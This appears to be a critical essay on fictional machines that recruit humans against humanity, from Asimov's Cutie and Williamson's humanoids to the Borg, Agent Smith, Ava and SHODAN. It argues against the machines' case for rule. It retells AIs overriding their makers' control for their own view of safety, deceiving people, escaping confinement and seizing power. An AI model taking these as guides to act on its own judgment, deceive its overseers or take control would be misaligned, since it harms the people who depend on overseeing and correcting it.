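Powell explains the mutiny by the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules built into every robot in Asimov's stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, so it must disobey any command that would get somebody hurt. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

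Powell concludes that Cutie's disobedience breaks no law. Cutie handles the beam better than the engineers can, and their mistakes could kill people on Earth, so the robot must keep them away from the controls. In doing so, Cutie is following the First Law "whether he knows it or not".

Powell's explanation is ingenious but rather convenient. Cutie does not believe that there are any people on Earth to protect, so Powell has to suppose that the law works below the level of Cutie's beliefs, and he has no more evidence for that than Cutie has for the Master. The same explanation would fit any disobedience that turned out well. The passage may also be an afterthought, since *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) traces the laws to "Runaround", which *Astounding* printed in 1942, the year after "Reason".

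In the introduction to his 1964 collection *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov wrote that he was tired of a stock plot, which he associated with Frankenstein and Rossum, in which robots destroy their creator. He thought of a robot as a manufactured article and expected its makers to design it for safety, as knife makers add hilts. His laws were a response to that plot. If engineers build obedience and harmlessness into every robot, the uprising can't start, and a writer has to find another story.

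Barthelmess and Furbach describe the hated plot in reverse, with the creator finally destroying the robot. They think it owes more to the legend of the golem than to *Frankenstein*. In the best-known version, a rabbi in sixteenth-century Prague makes a man of clay to protect the Jewish community, forgets one week to deactivate him for the Sabbath, and has to destroy him when he runs wild. The two descriptions are broadly compatible, since people in such stories destroy the creature for fear of what it will do to them.

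Barthelmess and Furbach object that Asimov's laws imply what he wanted to deny, that robots in general are dangerous and their makers must protect themselves. A harmless machine would not need a ban on killing people. They think this fear comes from Western culture, and point to the biblical punishments for people who try to be like God and to the machines that ruined workers' lives in the Industrial Revolution. In Homer's *Iliad*, by contrast, nobody fears the golden handmaids who help the god Hephaestus in his workshop, and in Japan the robot boy Astro Boy is a national hero. They admit, however, that experiments comparing Japanese and American university staff found no difference in attitude, which they attribute to the participants being so highly educated.

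The objection is right about what the laws presuppose, but this may not trouble Asimov much, since a hilt also implies that a knife can cut the person who holds it. Barthelmess and Furbach say that cars with automatic brakes protect people without any built-in laws, but engineers developed those brakes because cars kill people. The two end by proposing that governments ban robots that violate the First Law, with armed drones in mind, so they want to keep the rule and apply it to the people who build the machines.

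The objection is stronger as a point about storytelling. Asimov wanted readers to stop expecting robots to turn on people, yet each of his stories about the laws gives them reason to wonder how the laws might fail. The Polish scholar Smuszkiewicz observed in his survey that the plots of robot-uprising stories often depend on robots breaking or evading the laws, and he was especially interested in robots that endanger people without breaking any of them.

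### Robots that only want to help

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, is the best American example of this. It opens with a man named Underhill, who sells mechanical servants in an oversupplied market. He passes a new shop that advertises "The Perfect Mechanicals", with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The robots on sale are called humanoids, and the motto is their Prime Directive. It contains most of Asimov's first two laws. It puts obedience before protection, but when the two conflict the humanoids choose protection, as Cutie did in Powell's explanation.

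The humanoids make people give up anything that carries even a small risk of injury, which is almost everything. *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), a Schlock Value review, calls the story clever for making the machines extremely helpful rather than evil invaders. They don't despise humans or tell them that they are obsolete. They have no need to, because Underhill can see from his own trade that nobody will want what he sells.

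The humanoids offer service, safety and, in the end, happiness. Their offer resembles the pension that Cutie offered the engineers, but Cutie barred the engineers from two rooms, while the humanoids forbid most human activities. Powell could tolerate being unneeded on one station because he had a ship home. Underhill has nowhere to go, because the Prime Directive requires the humanoids to extend their service from planet to planet.

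People can't refuse, either. The humanoids treat unhappiness as a medical problem and cure it with drugs or surgery. Underhill's lodger, an old scientist named Sledge, turns out to have invented them, and he tries to destroy them with a weapon he designed. When it fails, they operate on his brain, and he wakes with no complaint against them. Underhill, who helped him with the weapon, hurriedly assures his own humanoid that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation.

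Sledge and Professor Jameson both end up content with machines that altered them without their consent. The Zoromes replaced Jameson's body but left his mind alone, so his "I shall come" is his own decision, even if he had few alternatives. Because the humanoids changed Sledge's mind directly, readers cannot judge from his approval whether the humanoids deserve it.

Williamson doesn't mean the reader to side with the humanoids, but he gives them no bad motive, which makes the story more disturbing than one about a plain uprising. The title, "With Folded Hands," describes people who have nothing left to do with their hands, and Galaxy Press connects the gesture with obedience and submission. Williamson expanded the story into a novel, *The Humanoids*, in 1949.

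## Offers to humans in novels, film, television and games since 1960

The machines operated on Professor Jameson and the scientist Sledge without asking them, and heard their opinions only afterwards. In most of the ten stories below, which date from 1966 to 2025, the machine speaks to the human beforehand, and the human has some chance to answer. A few of these machines want converts, but more want an ally who stays human, usually because that person can reach something the machines can't.

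### The Cybermen's cure for weakness

The Cybermen first appeared in "The Tenth Planet", a four-part *Doctor Who* story by Kit Pedler and Gerry Davis that the BBC broadcast in October 1966. It is set in 1986 at a rocket base at the South Pole. As an unknown planet called Mondas approaches and a capsule carrying two astronauts loses power, three Cybermen, tall figures in silver suits, kill the guards outside, put on their parkas and walk into the tracking room.

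Their leader, Krail, tells the staff a short history of his people, according to the transcript at TARDIS Guide. Mondas was once Earth's twin, and its inhabitants were exactly like humans until their lives began to get shorter. Their scientists made spare parts and replaced their bodies piece by piece until almost nothing original remained. They kept their brains, but without "certain weaknesses", by which Krail means emotions. When Polly, one of the Doctor's companions, asks whether he has no heart, he answers that this was another of the weaknesses. The first human heart transplant took place little more than a year after the serial was broadcast.

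Mondas has nearly run out of energy and will drain the Earth's until the Earth is dead. Krail says the Cybermen can't stop this, so everyone must come to Mondas, where they will have no need of emotions. "You will become like us," he says. He offers freedom from disease, protection against heat and cold, and an unspecified "true mastery", then asks, "Do you prefer to die in misery?"

Krail argues from superiority, saying outright that Cybermen are stronger and more efficient than Earth people. In *R.U.R.*, Radius took human weakness as a reason for him to be master, but Krail says that humans have a condition his own people used to suffer from, and that he can treat it. Anyone who accepts this diagnosis has a reason to join him, whereas Radius's argument gives humans a reason only to obey.

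Nobody at the base accepts the offer. The scientist Barclay calls the plan ridiculous, the engineer Dyson suggests that they might prefer to take their chances on Earth, and Polly says they can't live with beings who have no feelings. Krail's one good reply comes when Polly is horrified that he doesn't care about the astronauts. He points out that people are dying all over her world and that she and her friends don't care about them. Polly says that these two deaths are avoidable, but many of the others must be too. The discussion ends when General Cutler, the base commander, gets hold of a Cyberman's weapon and shoots Krail.

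It is debatable whether this was an invitation. Krail says "must" as often as he asks, and he takes down names, ages and occupations as if the matter were settled. The only alternative he mentions is death on Earth, which his own planet is destroying. But he gives reasons, the humans argue with him, and they can still refuse while he is talking, so the scene just about qualifies as an invitation.

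Critics disagree about how much the conversion of humans into Cybermen matters to the story. The official summary of *The Tenth Planet* on DoctorWho.tv presents it as the danger the Doctor has to avert. Doux Reviews (2023) argues that the Cybermen mainly want the Earth's energy and that only a handful of later stories took their wish to convert others seriously. The transcript supports the second view, since Krail raises conversion only after the humans ask how they are supposed to survive.

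Krail may have been sincere, but anyone who accepted his offer would have joined a doomed planet. According to the episode guide *The Tenth Planet Part 4*, the Doctor warns that the energy drain will destroy Mondas too, and it does. Krail may also have been wrong that Cybermen are cured of emotion. h2g2's *Doctor Who Enemies* reports that they often show anger, fear and even sympathy, and often double-cross the allies they recruit. Tobias Vaughn, an industrialist in "The Invasion" (1968), helps them because he expects to rule the Earth afterwards, but turns against them when they decide to wipe out all life on it.

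### The Borg stop asking

The Borg, who entered *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, are also people with machine parts, joined in a single mind called the Collective. They convert whole species by force, which they call assimilation. At first they care only about technology. *The Totalitarianism of the Borg*, an ethics essay from the Prindle Institute, quotes the being who introduces them to the crew describing the ship as "something they can consume". By the two-part story "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), they want people as well, especially Captain Picard.

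The Borg abduct Captain Jean-Luc Picard and begin almost politely, telling him that he leads the strongest ship in the fleet and speaks for his people. *The Best of Both Worlds (episode)*, an article in the fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia Memory Alpha, includes the exchange that follows. The Borg say that they wish to improve themselves by adding humans' distinctive qualities to their own, and that human culture will adapt to serve theirs. Picard promises to resist with all his strength, and says that his culture is based on freedom and self-determination and that humans would rather die. The Borg call strength, freedom, self-determination and death each irrelevant, and tell him, "You must comply."

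Unlike Krail, who described some benefits, the Borg offer Picard nothing and don't try to show that his values are mistaken. They think that human cultures are "authority-driven" and will submit more easily to a human voice, so they convert him against his will. He then appears on the viewing screen as Locutus and tells his own crew that resistance is futile.

Locutus then argues for assimilation, which the Collective had not done. "We only wish to raise quality of life, for all species," he tells Worf, one of Picard's officers, who replies that he likes his species the way it is. Memory Alpha's article on Borg philosophy treats the claim as probably sincere, because the Borg seem unable to understand why anybody resists, but allows that Locutus may have been lying to calm the crew. The claim is hard to reconcile with the Borg's treatment of the Kazon, a species they refuse to assimilate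 because it would add nothing to them.

The historian Surekha Davies, in Reactor's *Resistance is futile* (2025), contrasts the Borg with the Federation, Picard's own alliance of planets, whose members join by choice. She adds that a small planet next to a large power may not have much of a choice. According to Memory Alpha, a rebel character in a later series finds the Federation more "insidious" than the Borg, who at least announce what they are going to do. The rebel has a personal quarrel with the Federation, but a polite offer can also be hard to refuse.

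The Prindle essay explains why a convert's opinion of the Borg is unreliable. It uses two models of total control from the philosopher Alan Haworth. In one, rulers leave people less room to act for themselves, and in the other they replace people's will with their own. The Borg do both, so a contented drone is no more reliable a witness than Sledge was after the humanoids operated on his brain.

*Star Trek* characters who leave the Borg Collective disagree about it. Picard is horrified by what happened to him. The Borg took Seven of Nine as a child, and another crew later cut her off from the Collective, both without her permission. She is less grateful than Picard to be freed, and complains that the people around her all give their own small opinions and lack "harmony, cohesion, greatness".

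In the film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), the Borg finally make an offer, but to a machine. Tor.com's *The line must be drawn here!* (2013) retells the plot in detail. The Borg capture Data, an android officer who would like to be more human, because he has locked the ship's computer and they need the code. Their Queen reverses the usual conversion by offering him flesh. She has human skin grafted onto him and then tries to seduce him. Data seems to give in and unlocks the computer, but when she orders him to destroy a human spacecraft, he misses on purpose and then kills her. He later admits to Picard that he considered her offer for 0.68 seconds, a very long time for an android.

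During the same confrontation, Picard offers to become Locutus again if the Queen lets Data go. He has come to believe that when the Borg assimilated him six years earlier, she wanted more than another drone. In the dialogue quoted on the wiki TV Tropes, he says that assimilating him wasn't enough and that "I had to give myself freely to the Borg." The Queen replies that he flatters himself. If he is right, his consent mattered to the Borg, or at least to their Queen, and they could not take it by force.

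### Two traitors and a messenger

Humans who join the machines without being converted usually have less noble reasons. In the 1978 *Battlestar Galactica*, Count Baltar helps the Cylons ambush the fleet that protects humanity's twelve colonies. In return, they promise to spare his own colony and let him govern it, but they destroy it with the rest. When Baltar protests, the Cylons' Imperious Leader replies that he has changed the bargain and asks how anyone could trust a man who was willing to see his own race destroyed.

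In the cinema version of the pilot, the Cylons execute Baltar. Their reasoning is harsh but makes some sense, because he was useful to them for his readiness to betray people who trusted him, and they know he could do the same to them. In the television series, a new leader instead gives him command of a warship that hunts the surviving humans. Both leaders promise him the power he wants, and neither tries to persuade him that machines are better than people.

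Cypher, the traitor in *The Matrix* (1999), asks for less. In that film the machines won long ago and keep most people asleep in a power plant, where they live in a simulation of the late twentieth century. Their bodies supply the machines with energy. Geoff Brumfiel of the American broadcaster NPR says in a conversation about films and current AI that this makes no thermodynamic sense (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*). It still matters to the plot, because machines that depend on humans for energy can't claim that humans are unnecessary.

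In *The Matrix* (1999), Cypher has been awake from the machines' simulation for nine years, fighting them from a cold ship where the food is slop. Over a steak that he knows doesn't exist, he tells Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, that "Ignorance is bliss". In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the film, he asks that the machines put his body back in the power plant, wipe his memory, and make him rich and important, "like an actor". In exchange, he will hand over his captain, Morpheus, who knows the access codes to the last human city. The scene begins with Smith asking whether they have a deal, so the film doesn't show who approached whom.

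Earlier, Smith had made a smaller offer to Neo, the hero. According to Filmsite, the agents would forget Neo's computer crimes if he helped them catch Morpheus. Neo rudely refused, and Smith sealed his mouth.

When Cypher bargains with Agent Smith in *The Matrix* (1999), Smith tells him, "Whatever you want, Mr. Reagan." Cypher doesn't need to hear that machines deserve to rule, because his complaint is about Morpheus, who he thinks tricked him into leaving the simulation and has ordered him about ever since. He says that if he has to choose between that and the Matrix, he chooses the Matrix. Smith talks about human inferiority while interrogating Morpheus, telling him that humans had their time, like the dinosaurs, and comparing them to a virus.

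In *The Matrix*, Agent Smith could have offered Cypher some sympathy. He tells Morpheus that he hates the simulation and its smell, and that he wants Zion's access codes so that he can leave. Cypher wants to return to the simulation, and both are sick of their assigned posts, but they never discuss it.

Cypher kills several of his crewmates and is about to unplug Neo when Tank, whom he had left for dead, shoots him. One agent remarks that the insider seems to have failed, and Smith says, "Never send a human to do a machine's job." Because Cypher dies, the machines never have to keep their promise. If they had put him back in the Matrix, he couldn't have known whether they had cheated him, since he had asked to remember nothing.

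*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) has a similar arrangement. Its villain is the Entity, an AI loose on the world's networks that is taking over one country's nuclear arsenal after another. In the previous film, *Dead Reckoning* (2023), a killer called Gabriel acted as its messenger but lost a key on which its safety depended. By the sequel, the Entity has dropped him and he is trying to control it himself. It also has a cult of human followers who look forward to the destruction. The Entity recruits people for its takeover with little argument, relying instead on predicting what they will do and telling them that the outcome is certain.

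### A common enemy

A machine can win over a human more easily when they share an enemy. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is the friendliest example, although the humans do the recruiting. The computer Mike runs much of the Moon for the Lunar Authority, which rules the convicts and their descendants who live there. Mannie, the technician who repairs him, discovers that Mike has become conscious, is lonely and wants to understand jokes.

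Mannie and two fellow conspirators ask Mike to work out their chances of overthrowing the Authority. He estimates about one in seven and joins the conspiracy anyway. Mike and the rebels have the same owner, so either side could appeal to a shared grievance. But Mike doesn't seem to resent his position much, and he joins because he likes his new friends and enjoys the game. He invents a human leader for the revolution, speaks as him on the telephone, and directs the bombardment of the Earth with rocks. The Moon wins its freedom, and neither Mike nor the rebels cheat each other. Mike stops talking after an attack damages his circuits, and Mannie goes on missing him.

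Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), has a stronger grievance than Mike, because Nathan, the technology tycoon who built her, keeps her locked up and plans to erase her eventually. Nathan invites Caleb, a young programmer from his company, to judge whether she is conscious. During power cuts, when Nathan apparently can't hear them, she tells Caleb not to trust him. Caleb later learns that she was right about Nathan, who chose him for his loneliness, modelled her face on his taste in pornography, and was really testing whether she could use him to escape.

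In *Ex Machina* (2014), Caleb reprograms the doors so that Ava can escape. She kills Nathan with the help of another robot and leaves Caleb locked inside. Brumfiel finds the ending frightening because it shows viewers that they never knew what she was thinking.

It is not clear that Ava breaks a promise to Caleb in *Ex Machina*. In the lines that the NPR programme plays, she asks him whether he wants to be her friend and whether it will be possible. He answers, "Of course. Why would it not be?" It is hard to find a moment when she lies to him about their future together, because the hopes are mostly his own, though she clearly encourages them. The argument from superiority comes from her maker, Nathan, much as it came from Domin and his managers in *R.U.R.* Nathan expects AIs to look back on humans one day as humans look at fossil skeletons.

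In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the common enemy is one man, Tony Stark, an arms manufacturer turned superhero. Stark creates Ultron to keep the peace, and Ultron decides that humanity is the obstacle to it. He offers Wanda and Pietro Maximoff, twins with superhuman powers from an Eastern European country, a chance to destroy Stark's team. When the twins were ten, a shell killed their parents, and they lay trapped for two days beside a second, unexploded shell with Stark's name on it. Ultron has a better claim to a shared grievance than any other machine in this section, since Stark made both him and the shell.

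Ultron is honest about wanting revenge on Stark. He also thinks humans must evolve or perish, and he doesn't tell the twins that he plans to lift a city into the sky and drop it like a meteor. When Wanda reads his mind and discovers the plan, the twins change sides a second time, and Pietro dies fighting him. The film shows the limit of recruiting people through a shared grievance, because the twins' quarrel was with one manufacturer, while Ultron's had grown to include everybody, including the twins' neighbours.

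*The Creator* (2023) treats the same subject but is sympathetic to the robots. Its hero, an American soldier who once infiltrated their side, eventually joins them in earnest, and the film presents this as the right choice. These robots, however, want only to be left alone, not to take over, and they insist that the nuclear explosion the Americans blame on them was a human mistake.

### Working for a machine without knowing it

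Some recruits would have refused if they had known who was asking. In the 2003 *Battlestar Galactica*, Gaius Baltar, a vain and brilliant scientist, gives his lover access to the defence computers because he believes she wants to help her employer win a contract. She is Number Six, a Cylon who looks exactly like a woman, and her access lets the Cylons disable the human fleet. She tells him what she is only when the attack is about to begin, then shields him from a nuclear blast with her body.

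Gaius Baltar has therefore done what Count Baltar did, but as far as he knew, no machine had made him an offer. He later deals with the Cylons more knowingly. He surrenders to them as president of the surviving humans, then lives on one of their ships and half hopes to discover that he is a Cylon himself, which would make him innocent because he would have betrayed nobody.

The new Cylons' case against humanity is mostly a moral one. Adama, the commander of the human fleet, says in a speech that people have never asked themselves why they deserve to survive. A Cylon prisoner later repeats this to him and adds that perhaps they don't deserve to. As in Čapek's play, the machines use an argument that came from humans.

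SHODAN, the AI in the video game *System Shock 2* (1999), hides her identity because of what she did in the first game, where she took over a space station and tried to destroy Earth's cities. In the second game, a soldier wakes aboard a starship with cybernetic implants and no memory. Something has infected the crew, and a scientist called Polito guides him by radio. About halfway through the game, he reaches Polito's office and finds that she is dead and SHODAN has been imitating her voice.

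The infection is a single mind with many bodies, called the Many. It came from SHODAN's own experiments and has rebelled against her, and she needs someone with hands to destroy it. Her appeal is close to the argument from shared grievance, except that SHODAN herself is the maker at fault. She keeps insulting the soldier, calling him an insect and his species a footnote to her own history, and rewards him with upgrades to his implants.

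The Many also urge the soldier to join them. They want him to give up his machine parts and become part of their mass of flesh, and they pity him for living alone in one body. SHODAN and the Many are thus both recruiting him, and both look down on individual humans. The player can't join the Many or refuse SHODAN, because the game doesn't progress unless he does what she wants. When the Many are dead, she casts the soldier aside and starts remaking reality to suit herself. After he defeats her, she openly invites him to join her for the only time in the game, and he refuses with one word and shoots her.

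### The ten stories compared

The last column of the table shows whether each story has the full plot, with its takeover, its invitation and its case against humanity.

| Story | Who approaches whom | What is on offer | Argument put to the recruit | Accepted? | Promise kept? | Full plot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Tenth Planet" (1966) | Cybermen, the staff of a polar base | Rescue, and a body without disease or feelings | Superiority | No | Not tested, but Mondas is doomed | Yes, narrowly |
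| "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990) | The Borg, Captain Picard | Nothing for him | Superiority | No. They convert him by force | They make none | No. It is a demand |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | Human rebels, the computer Mike | Friendship | Hardly any is needed | Yes | Yes | No. The humans rebel |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (1978) | Cylon leader, Count Baltar | His colony, under his rule | None | Yes | No | No. There is no argument from weakness |
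| *Battlestar Galactica* (2003) | Number Six, Gaius Baltar | Love, as he thinks | None | He doesn't know she is a machine | She saves his life | No. There is no open offer |
| *System Shock 2* (1999) | SHODAN, a soldier | Upgrades, and finally a place beside her | Common enemy, plus superiority | The alliance, yes. The place, no | No | Yes |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Agent Smith and Cypher meet. The film doesn't show who made the first move | Wealth, fame and forgetting | None | Yes | He dies before payment | Yes |
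| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Ava, Caleb | Friendship, perhaps love | Shared grievance | Yes | No | No. One robot escapes |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Ultron, the Maximoff twins | Revenge on Stark | Shared grievance | Yes, then they leave him | In part. He hides his real plan | Yes |
| *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | The Entity, Gabriel | Never quite clear | None beyond certainty of the outcome | Yes | No. It drops him | No. It hardly argues |

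Four of the ten stories have the full plot, if "The Tenth Planet" is counted with some leniency. Its Cybermen have living brains, so they aren't robots on the strict view that excluded Jones's Zoromes, and neither are the Borg. Any story about conversion will have this problem, because a convert keeps something human. *The Matrix* also needs a little leniency, because Smith makes his case against humanity to one man and his offer to another.

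In the two conversion stories, the machines argue that they are superior to humans, but they mostly don't when they ask a human to change sides. Telling someone that flesh is weak makes sense when offering to replace it, but is less relevant to a person who will stay human. Machines that want a human ally tend to appeal to something the person already feels, such as the twins' hatred of Stark or Cypher's dislike of the food. SHODAN is the exception, but by the time she brings up human inferiority, the soldier has nowhere else to go.

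The argument that humans are superfluous, which Čapek's managers and Asimov's Cutie both used, has almost vanished. No machine in the table uses it on the human it is trying to recruit, most likely because it would be untrue of that human. The machines need a person to find Morpheus, get past the locks on Nathan's doors, reach the defence computers or obtain the key in *Dead Reckoning*. Radius likewise needed Alquist when he offered him the earth for a formula.

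In six of the ten stories, a human knowingly accepts a machine's offer, counting the twins as one recruit. The machine cheats or deceives four of these recruits: Count Baltar, the soldier, Caleb and the twins. Gabriel's employer discards him after a failure, and Cypher dies before he can collect. None of the six get what they hoped for. The only recruit whose new friends treat it honestly is a computer that humans approached. The machines are sometimes betrayed too, as when the twins desert Ultron and Data deceives the Borg Queen.

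That pattern is strong, but it is evidence about storytelling. Most audiences would be dissatisfied if a traitor lived happily on his reward, and a writer who needs to punish him can have his new masters do it. Only Count Baltar's case gives the machines a reason for cheating that might apply outside fiction, since someone who has betrayed one side may well betray the next.

These ten stories also can't show how common the invitation is, because they are well known and most were chosen because a human joins the machines or comes close to it. A 2023 Associated Press guide to films about AI, which the Washington radio station WTOP carried, offers a rough comparison because its films weren't chosen for this purpose. It describes ten films, from *2001* and *The Terminator* to *WALL-E*, *Her* and *Interstellar*, and none of them has the full plot.

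In two of the ten, *Ex Machina* and *Blade Runner* (1982), a robot wins a human over. The replicants in *Blade Runner*, artificial people with a four-year lifespan, befriend a genetic designer who is ageing too fast and remind him that they have the same problem. He takes their leader to meet the head of the company that made them and dies during the visit. Adding him to the table would raise the number of betrayed humans to five, but choosing him for that reason would make the sample even less representative.

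## Does the robots' argument hold?

The robots in these stories usually lose, but losing a war doesn't refute an argument. No single character sets out the whole case. Radius stresses strength and skill, QT-1 says that humans have lost their function, and Agent Smith compares them to a virus. Assembled from speeches like these, the case goes as follows:

1. Machines surpass humans in strength, skill and intelligence.
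2. Machines now do all the useful work.
3. Whoever contributes nothing has no claim to rule, to use resources or to exist.
4. So humans should yield to the machines.
5. So a sensible human should join them.

The argument from superfluity depends on the second and third steps, which the argument from superiority skips. Neither argument is a reason to join, because whether machines have a right to rule is a separate question from whether a person would be wise to trust them or would benefit from joining them.

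### What ability entitles anyone to

Readers can easily accept that machines surpass humans in the stories, and some people expect this to happen in reality. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told *The Economist* that AI would probably exceed the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026), he compared the gap between AI and humans to the one between humans and chimpanzees, and said it was hard to imagine the chimpanzee being in charge.

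That may be a good prediction of who will end up in charge, but the robots claim that they ought to be. The comparison with chimpanzees does little to support that claim. People control chimpanzees, but many think it is wrong to hurt one for no reason and don't accept chimpanzees' lower intelligence as an excuse.

Human cases show more directly that ability doesn't determine worth. A newborn baby can do nothing useful, and some people are too ill or disabled ever to work, but their claim to live is as strong as an engineer's. A defender of the robots could answer that the baby will work later, but some people never will. The defender could then say that these people belong to a kind of creature that normally can work, but humans as a kind can still do everything they could do before the robots arrived. Radius's strength doesn't weaken their claim to live unless that claim depends on how they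 rank against others, and in that case the birth of every gifted child would slightly weaken everyone else's claim.

A ranking would also endanger the machines that appeal to it. QT-1 believes that the Master made it to replace the last humans, but it never considers that the Master might make a better robot. By its own reasoning, it would then have to give up the control room.

The argument from superiority is stronger if it is about competence. Passengers let a pilot fly the plane because she is good at it, and Powell leaves QT-1 at the controls for the same reason. But a pilot flies where the passengers have chosen to go. QT-1 keeps the beam steady to please the Master, and the people on Earth are lucky that the Master's supposed wishes match their needs. Williamson's humanoids are extremely good at preventing harm, but nobody can tell them to stop. Competence is a reason to give someone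 a job, but it is not a reason to let them choose the job's purpose or to give up the power to dismiss them.

In the final scene of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), quoted in Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines*, the computer that has taken over the world tells people that freedom is an illusion and "All you lose is the emotion of pride." It adds that being ruled by a machine hurts human pride less than being ruled by other humans. Someone who has never had any power might find this argument persuasive.

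Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, said something similar in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He pointed out that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. He thinks the present situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. The same reply works against Colossus, because people who have little power now still have reason to care who has it next.

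### Useful to whom

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) asks what is left for humanity if AI will one day do everything better than people, from industry to philosophy. The question is a real one, but anything useful is useful to somebody, and the robots' version of the question depends on leaving out who that is.

Endersby (2022) describes a machine, which became known as the Iron Man, that mill owners installed in British cotton factories in 1835 to stop strikes. It was useful to the owners partly because it made the spinners easier to do without, but the spinners were as useful to their families as before. Bailey (2014) makes the same point about the present in *Rude mechanicals*, writing that bosses who want to cut costs are the ones who take people's jobs, not robots. When the managers in *R.U.R.* called workers unnecessary, they meant that a factory could make more money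 without them.

The claim that humans are superfluous looks much weaker once we ask who benefits from the machines' work. If the machines work for humans, humans are still the purpose of the work, just as a diner still matters when somebody else cooks. Musk also expects machines to produce more than people could consume, and he concludes that governments could pay everyone a "universal high income". Domin expected much the same of his robots. If the machines work only for themselves, humans may well be useless to them, but that wouldn't justify killing humans, any more than robots' uselessness to whales would justify destroying robots.

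The principle that whoever contributes nothing has no claim to exist therefore amounts to a claim about power, that the weak live as long as the strong find them useful. This is a poor moral principle, but it could still be an accurate forecast. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's plans for the human future, thinks it is. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that superior posthuman beings would not keep ordinary people for long, because they would find them useless and in the way, using up resources. Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, reaches the opposite conclusion because he considers humans incredibly useful to an AI.

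Torres and Stock disagree about the facts, but both assume that people would survive only if they were useful to whoever was in charge. That isn't necessarily true, since many people keep dogs that do no work. Butler's other example, the horse, is less comforting, because farmers kept far fewer horses once they had tractors.

A machine that recruits a human usually needs him, as Radius needed Alquist, so it can't consistently claim that all humans are superfluous. It can still claim that it needs one person only until he finishes one task, as Agent Smith needs Cypher only for access to Morpheus. The recruit should find this narrower claim more alarming, because he becomes unnecessary as soon as he finishes.

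### The recruit's choice

The recruit can set aside who deserves to rule and ask what is likely to happen to him. Suppose he cares only about himself and cannot affect the outcome of the war. He rates a free life after a human victory at 100, a comfortable but unfree place on the machines' side at 60, and death at 0. If he refuses and the machines win, they kill him, and if he joins and the humans win, they hang him.

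Suppose he thinks that the resistance has a 20 per cent chance of success, and that the machines, if they win, are as likely to keep their promise as to break it:

- Refusing is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20.
- Joining is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 24, because the machines must both win and keep their word.

He joins, though it is close. If he put the chance of a kept promise at one in four, joining would be worth only 12 and he would refuse. In general, where *r* is the chance that resistance succeeds, *F* the value of a free life and *J* the value of a place with the machines, joining pays when the chance of a kept promise is greater than

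(*r* × *F*) / ((1 − *r*) × *J*)

With the numbers above, that comes to 20/48, or about 42 per cent. The table shows how the point at which joining becomes worthwhile changes with the other numbers.

| Chance that resistance succeeds | Chance of a kept promise needed, if the place is worth 60 | Chance of a kept promise needed, if the place is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 18% |
| 10% | 19% | 37% |
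| 20% | 42% | 83% |
| 30% | 71% | Joining never pays |
| 40% | Joining never pays | Joining never pays |

Joining therefore makes sense only for people who have nearly given up on winning. Even a guaranteed place worth 60 is worse than resisting if the resistance has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of winning.

It is harder to say how likely the machines are to keep their promise. The fate of fictional traitors is no guide, because writers like to punish them. But once the machines had won, no court could hold them to the bargain, and they would have no further use for the recruit. If they sincerely believe that useless beings have no claim to exist, that belief would then apply to him, so the more convincing they are, the less he should trust their offer.

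Friendship would protect humans better than the robots' argument. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) suggests that an AI with a deep shared history with particular people would have a stake in preserving them, because its memories of life with them would be part of what it is. Heinlein's Mike treats Mannie much this way.

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, treats identity as a matter of degree, which helps in judging offers of conversion. He says an update that wipes an AI's long-term memory or overwrites its character destroys the AI and replaces it, and he applies the same framework to people. If only half of a person would survive the operation, a place worth 60 is worth 30 to the person deciding, so the table has a column for how much of the person survives. Cypher asks the machines to leave him with no memory. He should have discounted the steaks heavily, because the rich actor eating them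 would remember nothing of Cypher's life.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the war will go the same way whatever the recruit does, since the machines want him because he can affect the result. If his treason cut the resistance's chances of winning from 20 to 5 per cent, joining would be worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 60 = 28.5, which is 8.5 more than refusing. The damage he does to the resistance therefore increases his expected gain from joining.

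He can ignore the damage only if other people don't matter to him. Hendrycks writes an agent's interest as the sum of *c* × *w* over everyone, where *w* is how well a person's life goes and *c* is how closely that person is connected to the agent. A complete egoist gives himself a *c* of 1 and everybody else 0. Suppose other people's lives are also worth 100 if the humans win and 0 if they lose. The treason then takes 15 points from each of them, and this loss outweighs the recruit's own gain of 8.5 if his *c* values for other people add up to more than about 0.57. One child whom he loves a little over half as much as himself is enough, as are a hundred acquaintances who each matter to him 0.6 per cent as much as he matters to himself.

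The machines could respond by offering places to the people a recruit loves, as the Cylons did when they promised to spare Count Baltar's whole colony. That would make joining more attractive, but the recruit would lose more if the machines broke their promise.

Whether resistance succeeds also depends on how many people join it. If enough people expect the humans to lose, they side with the machines and cause that defeat, much as frightened depositors can ruin a sound bank. A machine can therefore recruit people by persuading them that its victory is certain, without making any case against humanity. The Entity recruits people in roughly this way.

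Similar reasoning already exists outside fiction. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote that betting on the rise of machines has been the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades. Roon may be right about those decades, but machines still needed investors, engineers and customers then.

### Siding with slaves

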